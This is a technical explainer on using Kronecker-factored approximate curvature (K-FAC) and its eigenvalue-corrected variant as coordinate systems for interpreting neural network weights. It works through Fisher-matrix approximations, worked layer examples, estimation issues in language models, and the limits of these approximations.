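# Kronecker-factored curvature eigenbases as coordinates for interpreting neural network layers

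## Why the choice of coordinates matters for reading a weight matrix

A layer's weights form a table of millions of numbers, and its rows and columns are often a poor guide to what the layer does. The Kronecker-factored eigenbasis is another coordinate system for those weights. Each axis is a direction in which the weights can move, with an estimate of how sharply the network's error would rise if they moved that way. The name comes from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation that takes little compute and was first designed to speed up training. It has since interested researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

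### A layer as a matrix

Most of a network's weights sit in layers that compute s = W a, where a is the list of q numbers entering the layer (its activations), s is the list of p numbers leaving it before any nonlinear function is applied, and W is a p by q table of weights. The entry in row m and column n sets how much input n contributes to output m. Many layers also add a constant to each output. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) folds these constants into W by appending a 1 to the activations, so the same formula covers them.

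The same layer has many other descriptions. Choose p perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_p in the space of outputs and q perpendicular unit vectors v_1, …, v_q in the space of inputs. Then

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

Each u_i v_jᵀ is a rank-one matrix whose output depends only on the component of the input a along v_j and always points along u_i. The coefficient C_ij sets the strength of that link. The pq terms add up to W exactly, so writing W this way doesn't change the layer's output. The coefficients are the ordinary weights when each u_i and v_j is the axis of a single neuron.

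Every choice of u and v reproduces W exactly, so exactness is no reason to prefer one over another. The best-known choice, the singular value decomposition, leaves at most min(p, q) nonzero coefficients. But it depends only on W, not on which inputs occur or whether later layers use a given output.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron axes are arguably special because the nonlinear function usually acts on each neuron separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French").

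Sometimes a weight matrix is hard to read only because the axes are poorly chosen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored along two neuron axes. If the two feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Rotating back separates the features again.

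Superposition is harder to undo. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Once features outnumber neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). Superposition works because few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues show this with three feature directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next. If one feature is present with strength t, measuring along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one.

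No rotation helps in the three-feature case, because a plane can have only two perpendicular axes. Likewise, any basis of perpendicular vectors, including the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis, can undo a rotation but cannot give every feature in superposition its own axis.

Weights show a similar mismatch between parts and functions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) argues that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network, though perfectly accurate, is needlessly long and built from polysemantic parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) provides direct evidence of the mismatch. It splits the weights of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into learned rank-one components using parameter decomposition, a family of methods that look for weight components of which the network needs only a few on any one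 input. In the attention layer studied most closely, no query or key component was confined to a single attention head, the standard subdivision of such a layer. Attention to the immediately preceding words depended largely on one pair of components spread over several heads, and removing that pair's contribution destroyed this attention in all the heads that had it.

### The curvature of the loss

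One way to choose axes without relying on neurons is to ask which changes to the weights matter. The loss L measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data. Let θ be the list of all weights and d a small change to them. Then

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀ d + ½ dᵀ H d.

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry for two weights is the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other moves. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change d to the weights raises the loss by about ½ dᵀ H d.

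H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h changes the loss by ½ h t², and the changes from steps along different eigenvectors add. The effects of changing individual weights rarely add in this way. For example, a layer might have one output, s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, a loss of half the squared error, and two inputs that each have mean square 1 and nearly always agree, so that the average of a₁a₂ is 0.98. The curvature along each weight separately is 1, so the two look equally important. The eigenvectors of H are the sum and the difference of the two weight directions, with eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.0198, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it by 0.0002, about a hundredth as much. The layer depends on the sum of the two weights and hardly at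 all on how that sum is divided between them, which can't be seen by looking at each weight separately.

If a curvature eigenvalue is zero, the weights can move along its eigenvector without changing the loss, at least to second order. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this freedom obscures a network's structure, because many settings of the weights give the same function and an observer sees only one of them. The same line of work led to the local interaction basis, a coordinate system for activations. The paper also shows that the quadratic approximation can fail for larger changes to the weights. A loss of c²w² + w⁴ with a tiny c is almost flat near zero, but the fourth-power term dominates as w grows. Deleting a piece of a weight matrix is a large step, so low curvature makes it likely, but not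 certain, that the deletion is harmless.

A further difficulty is that training a real network usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues avoid this with a "behavioral loss", the average squared distance between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. The original weights minimize this loss by construction, and its curvature measures how fast the network's behavior changes, whether or not that behavior was correct.

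H is too large for the direct approach. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of H has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take over 1,100 terabytes to store at four bytes each. Software can multiply H by a vector without storing H, but a full set of eigenvectors for the layer would take as much storage as the block.

### The Fisher matrix as a stand-in

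The usual substitute starts by dropping part of the Hessian. The chain rule splits H in two, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out. For half the squared error, with a single output f(x, θ) and residual r = f − y,

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ r ∇²f,

where the sums run over the training examples. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss itself. For any loss that is convex in the outputs, its general form has no negative eigenvalues. The second term shrinks with the residuals and vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly.

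The Fisher matrix arrives at the same place from probability. For each input, draw a label y from the model's own predicted distribution, compute the gradient of the loss on that label, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. The average over inputs and labels is

F = E[∇ log p(y|x, θ) ∇ log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ].

The Fisher matrix F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error and for the softmax cross-entropy loss used to train language models, given matching scale factors. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that this is because the second derivative of either loss with respect to the network's outputs does not depend on the label. For softmax probabilities π, this derivative is diag(π) − ππᵀ whichever word comes next, so averaging over sampled labels does not change it.

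F also measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, which requires neither correct labels nor a minimum. Dangel and colleagues show that a small weight change d moves the model's predicted distribution by about ½ dᵀ F d in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Fisher matrix F is thus the curvature of a behavioral loss that uses KL divergence in place of squared distance. For interpretation, this is arguably a better reason to use F than its closeness to the Hessian.

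Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output s. As Martens and Grosse note, the gradient with respect to the weights is g aᵀ. Within one layer, the curvature given by F in the direction of a weight change D is therefore E[(gᵀ D a)²]. This is large only if D changes the layer's output for typical activations and the loss is sensitive to that change on the same inputs.

Much published code replaces the sampled labels with the true labels from the data. The result, called the empirical Fisher, is not an estimate of F. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The curvature with respect to its output score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is also the value of the true Fisher. The empirical Fisher uses only the squared gradient for the correct label, which is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the right value. On perfectly fitted data it falls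 to zero, while the Hessian generally does not. Kunstner and colleagues find that the two Fishers agree near a minimum only if the model can match the true distribution and has enough data for its size, conditions they consider unlikely in practice. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, also judges the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. Reading weights through the empirical Fisher therefore risks discarding the directions behind the network's most confident correct answers. The true Fisher takes no more computation, since one sampled label per input gives an unbiased estimate.

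### What would count as a unit of computation

The directions in which the loss curves most or least, as measured by the Fisher matrix, might correspond to things the network computes, because a direction with no curvature has no first-order effect on the network's predictions for any input in the average. There are also two reasons to doubt this. Curvature is an average over data, so a direction that is essential on one word in a million can rank below one that matters slightly everywhere. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, whereas features in superposition are not.

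A computational unit is a part of the network that does one describable job. The output depends on it for inputs where that job arises, and removing it on any other input leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but deleting them should not change the output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

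Removing a candidate component is therefore the first test to try. The behavior attributed to it should fail, and other behavior should survive. Removing many candidates at once can mislead, because two components with opposite effects may cancel, so deleting both does no harm even though deleting either one alone does. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) require that the components an input does not need can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, and they search for the most damaging combination. Their components meet this requirement only partly. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160 steps, though they do not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable.

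A candidate should also be in use on few inputs, though how few depends on how often its job arises. In the same model, an average position in the text needed 205 of roughly 10,000 active components, about 2%. The two components behind attention to preceding words were in use at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, which is reasonable because that job comes up at nearly every word.

A real unit should also reappear when someone repeats the analysis on a different sample of data, but eigenvectors don't always do so. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is equally valid, and if they are nearly equal, a little sampling noise can rotate the pair a long way. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is well separated from the others is much safer to interpret.

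The most demanding test is whether a description of the candidate predicts its behavior. A researcher describes what the component does after seeing some inputs, then uses that description to predict when it will be in use on new inputs and what removing it will change. Many published evaluations check only the first prediction, and Shi and colleagues report a reason to distrust them. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, scored nearly as well on several such evaluations when their directions had barely moved from random starting values. Shi and colleagues reserve the highest of their six levels of evidence about a feature for descriptions that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to.

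## Building the eigenbasis from activation and gradient covariances

For a layer with a p × q weight matrix, the layer's block of the Fisher matrix has (pq)² entries, far too many to store. K-FAC approximates the block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, the covariance of the activations entering the layer and the covariance of the gradients at its output. Standard software finds the eigenvectors of each small matrix, and the Kronecker products of every pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, form the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis.

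### From one large matrix to two small ones

On a single example the gradient of the loss with respect to W is g aᵀ, so the entry for the weight in row m and column n is g_m a_n. Stacking the rows of this matrix into one long vector gives g ⊗ a. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the left factor by the whole of the right factor. The layer's exact Fisher block is the average outer product of this vector with itself:

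F = E[(g ⊗ a)(g ⊗ a)ᵀ] = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ].

Each entry of F belongs to a pair of weights. For the weights W_mn and W_kl it is E[g_m g_k a_n a_l], the average of a product of four numbers. K-FAC splits this into two averages, E[g_m g_k] times E[a_n a_l]. Doing so for every pair of weights gives

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

The gradient factor G is p by p and the activation factor A is q by q. The literature usually calls them covariances, although they are computed without subtracting the mean. Their order in the Kronecker product depends on the convention for flattening the weight matrix into a vector. Martens and Grosse stack columns, which gives A ⊗ G, while PyTorch, the most common software for this work, stacks rows, which gives G ⊗ A. Dangel and colleagues warn that this mismatch is a common pitfall when implementing the formulas.

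The split is exact if products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. There is little reason to expect this, because a and g come from the same input. Martens and Grosse call the split a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. Sampling the labels from the model's own predictions helps, because g then averages to zero over the labels for any given input, which makes it uncorrelated with a. If a and g were also jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated would make them independent, and the split would be exact.

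Dangel and colleagues describe two cases in which K-FAC is exact. One is a dataset with a single example. The other is a network with only linear layers, trained with squared error, where the gradient statistics are the same for every input. They recommend both cases as tests of new code, though neither resembles a language model.

### The eigenvectors are rank-one matrices

Multiplying G ⊗ A by a stacked weight change D gives the stacked form of G D A. If D is u_i v_jᵀ, where u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i and v_j an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, then

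G u_i v_jᵀ A = λ_i μ_j u_i v_jᵀ.

So each u_i v_jᵀ is an eigenvector of the K-FAC matrix. These pq eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another and form a complete basis. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) used these coordinates to speed up training in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, which gave the basis its name. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they found that the gradient's components were far less correlated in the eigenbasis than in the original coordinates, where each component corresponds to one weight.

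*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies the basis to language models and calls the eigenvalue Π_ij = λ_i μ_j the component's curvature mass. The factor μ_j is the mean square of the activations along v_j, and λ_i is the mean square of the gradient along u_i. A component therefore has high curvature mass if the layer's input is often large along v_j and the loss is sensitive to the layer's output along u_i. The product can differ from the actual mean square of the weight gradient along the component, and EK-FAC corrects this error.

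To express W in these coordinates, collect the u_i as the columns of U_G and the v_j as the columns of U_A. The coefficients are then

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A.

This rotates the output and input spaces separately, so the sum of the squared coefficients equals the sum of the squared weights. Changing the coefficient C_ij by δ is predicted to increase the loss by ½ Π_ij δ², and, as with any curvature eigenvectors, the predicted increases for different coefficients add up.

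### A layer with two inputs and two outputs

Take a layer with

A = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], G = [[1, 0], [0, 0.01]], W = [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

The two inputs are equally large on average and positively correlated. The loss is 100 times as sensitive to the first output as to the second. The layer doubles each input.

The eigenvectors of A are v_1 = (1, 1)/√2, with μ_1 = 4, and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2, with μ_2 = 1. They are the shared part of the two inputs and the difference between them. G is already diagonal, so u_1 and u_2 are the output axes themselves, with λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 0.01. This gives

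C = √2 [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and Π = [[4, 1], [0.04, 0.01]].

Every coefficient has size √2, so removing a component costs ½ × 2 × Π_ij, which is Π_ij itself:

| Component | Link it provides | C_ij | Π_ij | Predicted loss increase if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 v_1ᵀ | shared part to output 1 | √2 | 4 | 4 |
| u_1 v_2ᵀ | difference to output 1 | √2 | 1 | 1 |
| u_2 v_1ᵀ | shared part to output 2 | √2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
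| u_2 v_2ᵀ | difference to output 2 | −√2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Keeping only the largest component leaves √2 u_1 v_1ᵀ = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The predicted loss increase is 1 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.05, and a direct calculation gives the same total. The first output changes from 2a_1 to a_1 + a_2, an error of a_2 − a_1, whose mean square is 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2. Half of that, times the sensitivity of 1, is 1. The second output changes from 2a_2, which has mean square 10, to zero. Half of 10, times the sensitivity of 0.01, is 0.05.

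The trimmed layer is a reasonable substitute because the inputs tend to agree, so a_1 + a_2 is usually close to 2a_1. But keeping both components that feed the first output gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which has a predicted loss increase of only 0.05 and a single nonzero weight in the original coordinates. A researcher who could keep only one number would therefore do much better here with an ordinary weight than with an eigenbasis coefficient.

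The example favors neuron axes because W is diagonal in them. If W were [[1, 1], [0, 0]] instead, it would have two nonzero weights but only one nonzero coefficient in the eigenbasis. The eigenbasis ranks directions by curvature, but W isn't used to choose those directions, so nothing pushes W's coefficients toward zero.

### Dense coefficients and the nonlinearity

In a real layer, C is usually dense and has as many entries as W, so a smaller representation has to come from discarding low-curvature components, not from the change of coordinates. The singular value decomposition would make the coefficient matrix diagonal, but its directions match those of the eigenbasis only if the weights align with the statistics of the activations and gradients. Merullo and colleagues suggest that W may be most sensitive along the leading eigenvectors of A, though they do not test this directly.

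A nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately does not commute with a rotation, so the layer's output has to be returned to the neuron axes before the function is applied. For example, a ReLU turns the output s = (1, −1) into (1, 0). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, s is (0, √2). Applying the ReLU to those coordinates changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The components of one layer therefore don't connect one to one with those of the next. A signal along a single u_i usually spreads over many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on all the other signals reaching it.

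The eigenvectors also depend on the scale of each neuron. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. If the neuron is the first input in the example above, A becomes [[250, 15], [15, 2.5]], and the top eigenvector, which was halfway between the two inputs, moves to within four degrees of the first. Martens and Grosse prove that such rescalings don't affect the training steps of a basic version of K-FAC, one without the damping that limits the size of the steps. The rescalings do affect the eigenvectors, which carry over to new coordinates only under rotations. The interpretation of a component therefore depends partly on the scale that training happened to give each neuron.

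### Estimating the two factors

The activation factor requires only a forward pass, since activations don't depend on labels. Dangel and colleagues describe three options for the gradient factor. An exact calculation takes one backward pass per network output, which for a language model means one per vocabulary entry. Sampling labels from the model's predictions takes one backward pass per sample, and usually only one sample is used. The empirical Fisher saves a pass during training by reusing gradients already computed, but a finished network has none to reuse. With the empirical Fisher, g also no longer averages to zero for each input.

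One label per example, sampled from the model, seems to be enough to estimate the gradient covariance. Martens and Grosse got good estimates from one extra backward pass, and running it on only an eighth of each batch had little effect on the training steps. Merullo and colleagues also sample labels from the model.

A language model adds a complication, because it applies the same W at every position in a text. If a_t and g_t are the activation and gradient at position t, the weight gradient for the whole text is Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ. Its outer product with itself contains terms that link every position to every other. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, describe two ways of handling this:

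- K-FAC-expand drops the terms that link different positions and treats each position as a separate example. A is then the average of a_t a_tᵀ over all positions in all texts.
- K-FAC-reduce averages the activations over each text and sums the gradients, then forms one outer product of each per text.

For a network of linear layers with squared error, K-FAC-expand is exact if the loss has a separate term for each position, and K-FAC-reduce is exact if the network sums or averages over positions before computing a single loss. Language models have a loss at each position, which favors K-FAC-expand, but Eschenhagen and colleagues show that it isn't exact even for very simple transformers, because attention mixes positions. K-FAC-reduce is faster, taking 70% as long as K-FAC-expand on a small GPT-2-style model.

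K-FAC-expand looks like the better choice for interpretation. Suppose a feature pushes the activations by +1 along some direction at half the positions in a text and by −1 at the rest. Its average over the text is zero, so K-FAC-reduce would give that direction no activation, while K-FAC-expand would give it a mean square of 1. Merullo and colleagues in effect use K-FAC-expand, averaging the outer products over all positions except the last in each sequence. Implementations scale differently for text length. A constant factor doesn't change the eigenvectors or their ranking, but it does change any predicted loss increase.

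How much data the factors need depends on which eigenvectors matter. At the very least, the number of positions must exceed p and q, or some eigenvalues will be zero simply for lack of data. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 7 billion parameters. For Gaussian data with n independent samples, the estimate of v_j picks up a stray contribution from v_k of typical size

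√(μ_j μ_k / n) / |μ_j − μ_k|.

With 20 million independent samples, if two eigenvalues differ by 1%, each estimated eigenvector has a stray component of about 0.02 along the other, a rotation of slightly more than one degree. If the eigenvalues differ by 0.01%, the data are not enough to separate the two eigenvectors. But neighboring tokens are far from independent, and the 20 million tokens came from about 39,000 sequences of 512. If each sequence counted as only one sample, the same 1% gap would allow a rotation of more than 25 degrees. The true rotation is somewhere in between, and comparing eigenvectors computed on two halves of the data is a simple check. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the most suspect, since Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable.

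Building the eigenbasis is possible because the two factors contain only p² + q² numbers, compared with (pq)² for the full curvature matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that is 33.6 million numbers, or 134 megabytes instead of over 1,100 terabytes. The time to compute the eigenvectors grows as p³ + q³ instead of (pq)³. The factors still take at least twice as much memory as the layer's own weights, because p² + q² is never less than 2pq. With 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the activation factor alone is four times the size of W. Eschenhagen and colleagues note that K-FAC's memory use can be prohibitive.

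### What the approximation discards

K-FAC averages over a and g separately, which discards information about which activations occur with which gradients. Suppose a layer receives two kinds of input equally often. On one kind, only a_1 is active and only s_1 affects the loss. On the other, only a_2 is active and only s_2 affects the loss. If the active entries of a and g all have size 1, A and G both equal half the identity matrix, and K-FAC assigns a curvature of 1/4 to each of the four weights. The true curvature is 1/2 for W_11 and W_22. It is zero for W_12 and W_21, because the activation each one multiplies is never active when its output affects the loss. The eigenvectors of A and G can't recover this pairing, since every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. This is a serious loss for anyone looking for computational units, because a unit is by definition needed on some inputs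 and not on others.

Martens and Grosse measured the error from this assumption in a small digit classifier. They express it in terms of cumulants, which measure dependence among several variables beyond their means and covariances. Summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the error was 2894.4, against an upper bound of 4134.6 calculated from the cumulants. The bound is a fair guide to the error's size, but neither number measures the error relative to F.

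*Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues, 2022) measures K-FAC's relative error throughout training, using the exact Fisher block of one layer in each of three small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input). In the autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, the difference between K-FAC's matrix and the exact block peaked at about 6.5 times the size of the exact block. Replacing the block with zeros would give a relative error of 1. K-FAC's matrix must therefore have been at least 5.5 times the size of the exact block, which can happen when large activations coincide with small gradients. The result does not prove that the eigenvectors' directions were wrong, because each comparison used a single batch of data and an error in overall size would leave the eigenvectors unchanged.

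The same experiments included the best possible approximation by a single Kronecker product, which had lower error than K-FAC throughout. The formulas of Koroko and colleagues imply that this best fit weights each example in the activation factor by gᵀGg, a measure of the size of its gradient. K-FAC weights every example equally, so activations that are common but have little effect on the loss can dominate A. The two approximations still trained the networks about equally well, so training success is evidently a weak test of a curvature matrix's accuracy.

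The full Fisher matrix has a block for each pair of layers, but K-FAC as used here also drops every block that links two different layers. Martens and Grosse found that, in their digit classifier, dropping these blocks gives a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good one of its inverse. Training needs only the inverse, but ranking components by curvature requires the matrix itself. For example, in the ReLU rescaling described above, increasing a neuron's incoming weights by 1% and reducing its outgoing weights to match doesn't change the loss. Each layer's own block generally gives a predicted increase in the loss for its half of the change, and the terms that cancel these increases are in the dropped blocks that link the two layers.

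## Correcting the eigenvalues and checking the fit

K-FAC discards information about which activations occur with which gradients. George and colleagues introduced EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), together with the eigenbasis, and it recovers part of this information. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors u_i and v_j but replaces each curvature mass λ_i μ_j with the curvature measured along the corresponding component.

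### Measuring the curvature of each component

On one example the weight gradient is g aᵀ, and the amount of it along u_i v_jᵀ is (u_iᵀ g)(v_jᵀ a). EK-FAC uses the mean square of this number:

s_ij = E[(u_iᵀ g)² (v_jᵀ a)²].

K-FAC's value is λ_i μ_j = E[(u_iᵀ g)²] E[(v_jᵀ a)²]. The corrected value, E[(u_iᵀ g)² (v_jᵀ a)²], differs from it by the covariance of (u_iᵀ g)² and (v_jᵀ a)². This covariance is positive if the layer's input tends to be large along v_j on the same examples where the loss is sensitive to the output along u_i, and negative if these tend to be different examples.

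Under K-FAC, each curvature is a number for the output direction times a number for the input direction, so the input directions rank in the same order for every output direction. If v_1 has four times the curvature of v_2 for one output direction, it has four times the curvature for all of them. K-FAC therefore can't describe a layer in which u_1 depends on v_1 while u_2 depends on v_2, but EK-FAC can because it has a separate number for each component.

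The correction takes one extra pass over the data, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes, because the eigenvectors have to be known before measuring along them. The s_ij take as much storage as W. In a language model, an implementation can square each position's contribution separately or sum the contributions before squaring. Summing first keeps the terms between positions that K-FAC-expand drops.

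### Why no other diagonal fits better

Let Q be the orthogonal matrix whose columns are the stacked components u_i v_jᵀ, and let D be any diagonal matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotations don't change it, so

‖F − Q D Qᵀ‖² = ‖QᵀFQ − D‖² = Σ_k ((QᵀFQ)_kk − D_kk)² + Σ_{k≠l} ((QᵀFQ)_kl)².

D appears only in the first sum, which is zero when D_kk = (QᵀFQ)_kk. For the component u_i v_jᵀ, that diagonal entry is s_ij. EK-FAC is therefore the best approximation that is diagonal in this basis. K-FAC uses the same basis with a different diagonal, so it can never fit better, and the size of its disadvantage follows directly:

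‖F − F_K-FAC‖² = ‖F − F_EK-FAC‖² + Σ_ij (s_ij − λ_i μ_j)².

The proof also shows that EK-FAC's squared error is ‖F‖² − Σ_ij s_ij², so its relative error never exceeds 1. K-FAC's relative error has no such limit, and it was several times larger than 1 for one of the autoencoders that Koroko and colleagues tested.

The Frobenius norm gives little weight to errors in small eigenvalues. Overestimating a curvature of 0.001 tenfold counts a millionth as much as overestimating a curvature of 1 tenfold. This matters when looking for components that are safe to delete. *How Bregman Divergences Shape Shampoo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of error measures, some of which give small eigenvalues much more weight. It follows from the paper's formulas that s_ij is the best diagonal under every measure in the family. The error is always the sum of a separate term for each D_kk and a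 remainder that doesn't depend on D, and each term is smallest when D_kk = (QᵀFQ)_kk. K-FAC might still do better at a particular task. George and colleagues point out that a closer fit to F does not guarantee a better training step, because the step depends on the inverse.

The correction leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the components u_i v_jᵀ and their coefficients C_ij stay the same and only the ranking changes. It also leaves the second sum in the proof, the off-diagonal part, unchanged. This part does not affect the predicted increase in loss from removing one component, since ½ s_ij C_ij² is exactly what the Fisher matrix predicts. It matters when several components are removed together, because EK-FAC adds up their separate increases and ignores their interactions.

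### Two mechanisms that never fire together

The layer with two equally common kinds of input, to which K-FAC assigned a curvature of ¼ everywhere, shows what the correction can do and where it fails. We can think of the layer's two real links as mechanisms. If e_1 and e_2 are the neuron axes, the link from input 1 to output 1 is active when a = g = e_1, and the link from input 2 to output 2 is active when a = g = e_2.

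Along the neuron axes, EK-FAC gives the exact values, ½ for the two mechanisms and 0 for the two crossed links, so it recovers which input goes with which output.

But because A and G are both ½I, software could also return axes turned by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, for both inputs and outputs. In that basis (u_iᵀ g)² and (v_jᵀ a)² equal ½ on every input, so every s_ij is ¼ and EK-FAC is no better than K-FAC. The pairing is entirely in the off-diagonal entries. For example, the gradients along u_1 v_1ᵀ and u_2 v_2ᵀ are always equal, and a diagonal matrix can't represent this perfect correlation.

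Unequal firing rates determine the eigenbasis. For example, if the mechanisms fire on 60% and 40% of inputs, A and G both have eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, so their eigenvectors must be the neuron axes.

| Firing rates | Basis | Method | Curvature of links 1→1, 2→1, 1→2, 2→2 | Frobenius error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | any | K-FAC | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | neuron axes | EK-FAC | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 |
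| 0.5 and 0.5 | turned by 45° | EK-FAC | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | neuron axes | K-FAC | 0.36, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | neuron axes | EK-FAC | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 |

(In the turned basis, the four values belong to the turned components instead of the links.)

With unequal rates, K-FAC's error is worse than blurring. Unlike EK-FAC, it ranks the two crossed links, which have no effect on the loss, above the second mechanism. Keeping only the top three components by K-FAC's ranking would therefore delete a working mechanism and keep two useless links.

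Both factors need distinct eigenvalues. If the second mechanism had larger activations than the first but gradients of the same size, the v_j would be fixed but the u_i would still be arbitrary, and rotating the outputs by 45 degrees would again hide the pairing.

Exact curvature wouldn't identify the two links either when the rates are equal. F then has the eigenvalue ½ twice, so any mixture of the links is an eigenvector, including the identity matrix scaled to length 1. However, the two links are the only mixtures of rank one. Searching for rank-one matrices can therefore identify mechanisms that the eigenvectors of the full Fisher matrix leave mixed, provided the search isn't limited to one arbitrary choice of u and v.

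### How close the curvature is to diagonal

The early evidence that the eigenbasis nearly diagonalizes curvature consists mostly of plots. The weaker correlations that George and colleagues reported come from a pair of plots covering 250 parameters in the second layer of a small sigmoid network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. A year later, Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) published a similar pair in *EigenDamage* for the second layer of a three-layer ReLU network, also trained on MNIST. They used the small correlations to justify pruning in the eigenbasis.

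A plot of a few hundred parameters is weak evidence about a layer with millions, because many tiny correlations can add up. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, all 16.8 million components have equal curvature, and every pair has a correlation of only 0.001. A correlation plot would look diagonal, but the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries would be nearly 17 times that of the squared diagonal entries, and EK-FAC's relative error would be 0.97.

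George and colleagues also compared eigenvalues during training, in a layer small enough to compute the full matrix. K-FAC's eigenvalues were soon far from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. The comparison also tests EK-FAC's basis, since its eigenvalues can match the true ones only if the matrix has no off-diagonal part in that basis. But K-FAC did worse partly because its eigenvalues were out of date, as the experiment computed the eigenbasis once, at the start, and then updated only EK-FAC's eigenvalues.

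A direct measure would be the share of the squared Fisher matrix that lies on the diagonal, Σ_ij s_ij² / ‖F‖². In the two-mechanism example it is 100% along the neuron axes and 50% in the turned basis. The measure doesn't require storing F, because

‖F‖² = E[(gᵀg′)² (aᵀa′)²],

where (a, g) and (a′, g′) come from two independently drawn examples. A researcher could therefore estimate it for a large language model by sampling pairs, and compare the eigenbasis with the neuron axes or with a random basis.

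For transformers, the closest published evidence comes from comparing subspaces. Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and a hidden size of 128, then computed full 16,384 by 16,384 second-moment matrices for the query, value and output projections in one block. They used gradients averaged over batches of real text, so these are not Fisher matrices with sampled labels. No single Kronecker product matched any of these matrices exactly, and the leading eigenvectors of the Kronecker fits overlapped only partly with those of the full matrices.

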